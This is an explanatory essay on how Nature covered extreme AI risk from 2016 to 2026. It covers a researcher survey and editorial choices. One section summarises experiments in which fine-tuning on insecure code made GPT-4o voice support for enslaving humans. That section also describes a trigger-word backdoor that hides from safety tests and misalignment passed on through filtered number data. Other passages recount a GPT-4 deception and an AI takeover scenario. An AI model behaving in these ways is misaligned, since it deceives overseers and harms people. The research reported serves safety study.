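On 25 August 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nature published *How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits*, which also appears to be an editorial. Its summary credits Europe's lawmakers with "a lot of the heavy lifting" on regulation. Europe's rules cover both biased hiring software and loss of control over the most powerful models, so this praise does not show which risk the editors had in mind. But the headline suggests they thought ordinary regulation could manage the risks and keep the benefits.

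### Two features about danger

*Nature*'s journalists became much more interested in dangerous AI behaviour. *Volume 646 Number 8084* (2025), an October issue, lists two long news features, one of them about large language models (LLMs) and titled "AI models that lie, cheat and plot murder: how dangerous are LLMs really?" According to the journal's summary, tests had revealed deceptive and harmful behaviour, which raises the question of what this means for research and policy. The editorials in that issue were about public health and the European Union's research fund.

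On 21 April 2026, *Nature* reporter Elizabeth Gibney directly addressed the subject of the 2023 editorial in "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" The editorial's headline was an instruction to stop talking about AI doomsday, whereas both of these features have questions as headlines, which at least leave the answer open.

The fullest account of Gibney's feature is in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. *AI末日论* ("AI doomsday theory"; Zhang, 2026) draws on the feature and opens with a scene from the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scene, a system called Consensus-1 controls the world's governments and electricity grids by 2035. To make room for solar panels and robot factories, it quietly releases a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone, and it keeps a few survivors as pets.

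Zhang presents the argument for worry in two steps. First, Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, says a system can be dangerous without truly understanding the world, because what matters is what it can do. Second, developers may train a model to be honest, complete its tasks and improve itself, and when these aims conflict, it may resolve the conflict in a catastrophic way. In the *AI 2027* story, removing obstacles repeatedly succeeds in training, and the system later kills people by the same logic. Zhang also reports that Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, had never considered herself a doomer but had become really nervous in the previous few months.

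Sceptics get about as much room. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, sees no particularly credible route to extinction. Casey Mock of Duke University argues that success in controlled fields such as programming does not mean AI can cope with real-world complexity. The coverage also corrects a famous story in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would solve an online test for it. Researchers had prompted the model towards that deception.

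The feature still included the distraction argument, but now as one person's opinion. Sasha Luccioni, who had called the pause letter "misdirection" in 2023, warned that portraying AI as the technology that will decide humanity's fate could redirect money and policy attention. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, warned against underestimating the danger if AI's abilities keep growing faster than the means of governing it. The feature's balance doesn't prove that the editors' own views had become more balanced, because a reporter can leave the argument open while an editorial writer has to take a side.

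### The survey behind the 3 per cent

The most widely repeated figure from Gibney's article was 3 per cent, the share of AI researchers who reportedly worry most about existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post written six days after the article, treats the figure as a sign that public debate is "badly miscalibrated". The post also claims that fear of extinction is pulling attention and money away from documented harms.

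The figure comes from a team at University College London, and Karanam explains their method in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam was the main person who read the answers and sorted them by subject. She acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement, but the team had first tried automated methods and found that they missed too much. The table gives some of the results for 3,718 answers.

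| Subject of the worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

On these figures, very few people's main worry is existential risk (about 126 answers) or bias (about 167). The answers cover around 50 subjects, so most subjects have a small share, including several that AI ethicists have studied for years. Anyone who cites the 3 per cent as evidence that extinction gets too much attention would have to draw a similar conclusion about privacy.

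The team also counted fears about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want, under a separate heading. Many answers appear under more than one heading (the shares add up to about 137 per cent), so adding the two figures could count some people twice. The share who mentioned either subject is between 4 and 7.4 per cent. Fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen might have been counted under malicious use, so the survey gives no total for extreme risk in the wider sense.

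Someone can also think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as their greatest worry. The answers therefore don't contradict the AI Impacts survey, whose median estimates were 5 or 10 per cent. But the open question has an advantage over that survey because it didn't prompt respondents to think about extinction.

The answers were also somewhat old. Zhang dates the survey to March 2026, but that was probably when the team released its paper. Karanam had already spent the summer reading the answers when she wrote about them in October 2025, a month after the publication of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which she mentions. The researchers had therefore replied well before the attack on Hugging Face or the industry's calls for a slowdown, either of which might have changed their priorities.

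The editors had argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms. If the fear came mainly from commercial interest, company researchers might mention it more often than university researchers, but Karanam found that about the same share of each group worried most about existential risk. However, the survey covered researchers, and the editors had complained about executives.

### Research on misaligned models

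*Nature* also began to publish experiments on how AI models go wrong in the ways that safety researchers fear. The clearest example is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues published on 14 January 2026. They studied what happens when a developer gives a model some extra training on one bad habit. Several of them worked for organisations concerned with AI safety, including Truthful AI in Berkeley, the Center on Long-Term Risk in London and the British government's AI Security Institute.

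The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 artificial programming tasks in which every sample answer contained code with an unexplained security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Unexpectedly, when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave plainly harmful advice. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about half.

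Betley and colleagues then tried to find out what in the training had caused this. Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as to teach a security class. The flawed code alone was not enough, and the researchers suggest that it mattered whether the assistant seemed to intend harm. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't develop the same broad misalignment either.

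The researchers got a similar effect with number sequences. They told one model to be evil, had it continue the sequences, and trained a second model on the results without including the instruction. The results often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The second model also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question's format was similar to the training material. The researchers also produced a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular word, so a safety test without that word would not detect the problem.

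*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* extends the number experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, which made it misaligned, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666, 911 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so they could pass on a fault that nobody would find by reading the data.

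These experiments give some support to the claim that developers do not fully understand or control what they build. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. The standard argument for extinction risk concerns a system that pursues a goal consistently and resists correction, while Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". Four-fifths of the trained GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. Much of the harm they describe would also count as a present harm if it reached the public, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can hurt someone today.

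The *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues, which calls for "a mature science of alignment", partly answers Cowen's complaint about missing journal papers. It does not estimate the probability of disaster, so it is not the kind of model Cowen asked for. But it shows that the editors would accept work by safety researchers when it was based on experiments.

### Outside writers on artificial general intelligence

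Two articles from 2026 disagree about how capable AI already is and what people should say about it. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, and called the evidence clear. Their claim conflicts with Wachter and Mittelstadt's view in 2023 that AI was not on a path to surpassing people. It doesn't imply a risk of extinction, because a machine could be as intelligent as a person and still do what it is told.

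Then on 21 August *Nature* ran *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026). The headline closely resembles the 2023 one, and the article's summary includes a complaint about "racing to replace people", which is similar to the editors' earlier worry about competition. But the article argues against artificial general intelligence as a goal and recommends tools that extend human expertise and create opportunities. Someone could agree with the whole summary and still consider extinction a serious danger. The article also seems to be a contributor's argument, so it should not be treated as *Nature* restating its 2023 editorial.

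### The editorials of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July and the calls for a slowdown in September gave the editors an opportunity to write about extreme risk again. Editorials from nine weekly issues between October 2025 and November 2026 show only some of what they chose to write about.

Three of those 16 editorials were about AI, all concerning its effects on science. In March 2026, Nature's editors asked how institutions, funders and publishers should respond to AI systems that carry out research (*Volume 651 Number 8107*). In May, they called for reforms to cope with a flood of AI-written grant applications (*Volume 653 Number 8113*). Two weeks later, they argued that AI agents could greatly speed up the search for new drugs but still needed people to form hypotheses, run experiments and catch invented results (*Volume 653 Number 8115*).

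Nature's editors didn't comment on Gibney's feature in the two issues after it appeared. They wrote about malaria in *Volume 652 Number 8111* (2026), and about scientific failure and the welfare of octopuses and their relatives in *Volume 652 Number 8112* (2026). In January, when Betley and colleagues published their paper, the editorial in *Volume 649 Number 8097* (2026) was about correcting errors in research.

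Nature's early October issue, *Volume 658 Number 8135* (2026), came out less than a month after Amodei's essay on slowing down. One editorial called for international oversight of brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. The other was about supplying decision-makers with research in a crisis, and its summary lists climate change, infectious disease and conflict. AI is not on that list, though the same issue reported that AI agents were flooding scientists with emails proposing collaboration and asking for money.

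By late November, AI appeared throughout the journal except on its editorial pages. Nature's *Volume 659 Number 8142* (2026) had a feature on mathematicians preparing to hand over most of their work to machines, and a research paper on an AI system that ran multi-step molecular biology experiments with limited human involvement. Someone worried about engineered pathogens would want to know whether such a system could help make one. The issue's two editorials were about HIV prevention and the failure of that month's climate summit.

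These nine issues are only about 15 per cent of those *Nature* published over the period. The article on Chinese AI governance and the August article on managing risk both appeared in other weeks, so an editorial on the slowdown could have too. In the sample, the editors wrote about AI mainly as something changing their readers' working lives, as one would expect from a journal for scientists.

### The position by late 2026

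The table sets out the main items by date. "Apparently" marks articles that read like editorials.

| Date | Article | Type | Author | Position on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | "Anticipating artificial intelligence" | Editorial | *Nature*, unsigned | Nobody can discount it, but other risks are more immediate |
| October 2016 | "There is a blind spot in AI research" | Outside comment | Crawford and Calo | Fear of the future distracts from deployed systems |
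| October 2016 | "Program good ethics into artificial intelligence" | Outside comment | Davies | Superintelligence would be hard to control |
| June 2023 | "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday…" | Editorial | *Nature*, unsigned | Talk of it distracts from present harms and benefits firms |
| By October 2023 | "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well" | Letter | Price and Connelly | Governments should address it alongside present harms |
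| January 2024 | "There are holes in Europe's AI Act…" | Editorial | Nature, unsigned | None in its headline or summary |
| October 2025 | "AI models that lie, cheat and plot murder…" | News feature | Journalist | Open question |
| Late 2025 | "China is leading the world on AI governance…" | Apparently editorial | Nature | Reports the fear without endorsing or dismissing it |
| January 2026 | "Training large language models on narrow tasks…" | Research paper | Betley and colleagues | Narrow training can cause broad misalignment |
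| February 2026 | "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?…" | Outside comment | Chen and colleagues | None in its headline |
| April 2026 | "AI doom warnings are getting louder…" | News feature | Gibney | Gives both sides |
| March and May 2026 | Three on AI in research | Editorials | *Nature*, unsigned | None in their headlines or summaries |
| 21 August 2026 | "Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence…" | Apparently outside comment | Contributor | Objects to the goal of replacing people |
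| 25 August 2026 | "How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits" | Apparently editorial | Nature | Approves of European regulation |

None of these editorials withdraws or repeats the 2023 position. Other scholars continued to treat the old editorial as current. Hoes and Gilardi, who were testing the distraction argument, cited it in April 2025 without mentioning any later statement from the journal. They would have had good reason to mention it if the editors had publicly changed their minds by then.

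The single sentence from late 2025 is the best evidence of a quieter change, but it is limited. Its writers were following up a news report from a week earlier that had listed existential catastrophe among AI's risks, and they may have just repeated its point. A different person may also have written the sentence, and because the editorials are unsigned, readers can't tell whether the author or the view changed.
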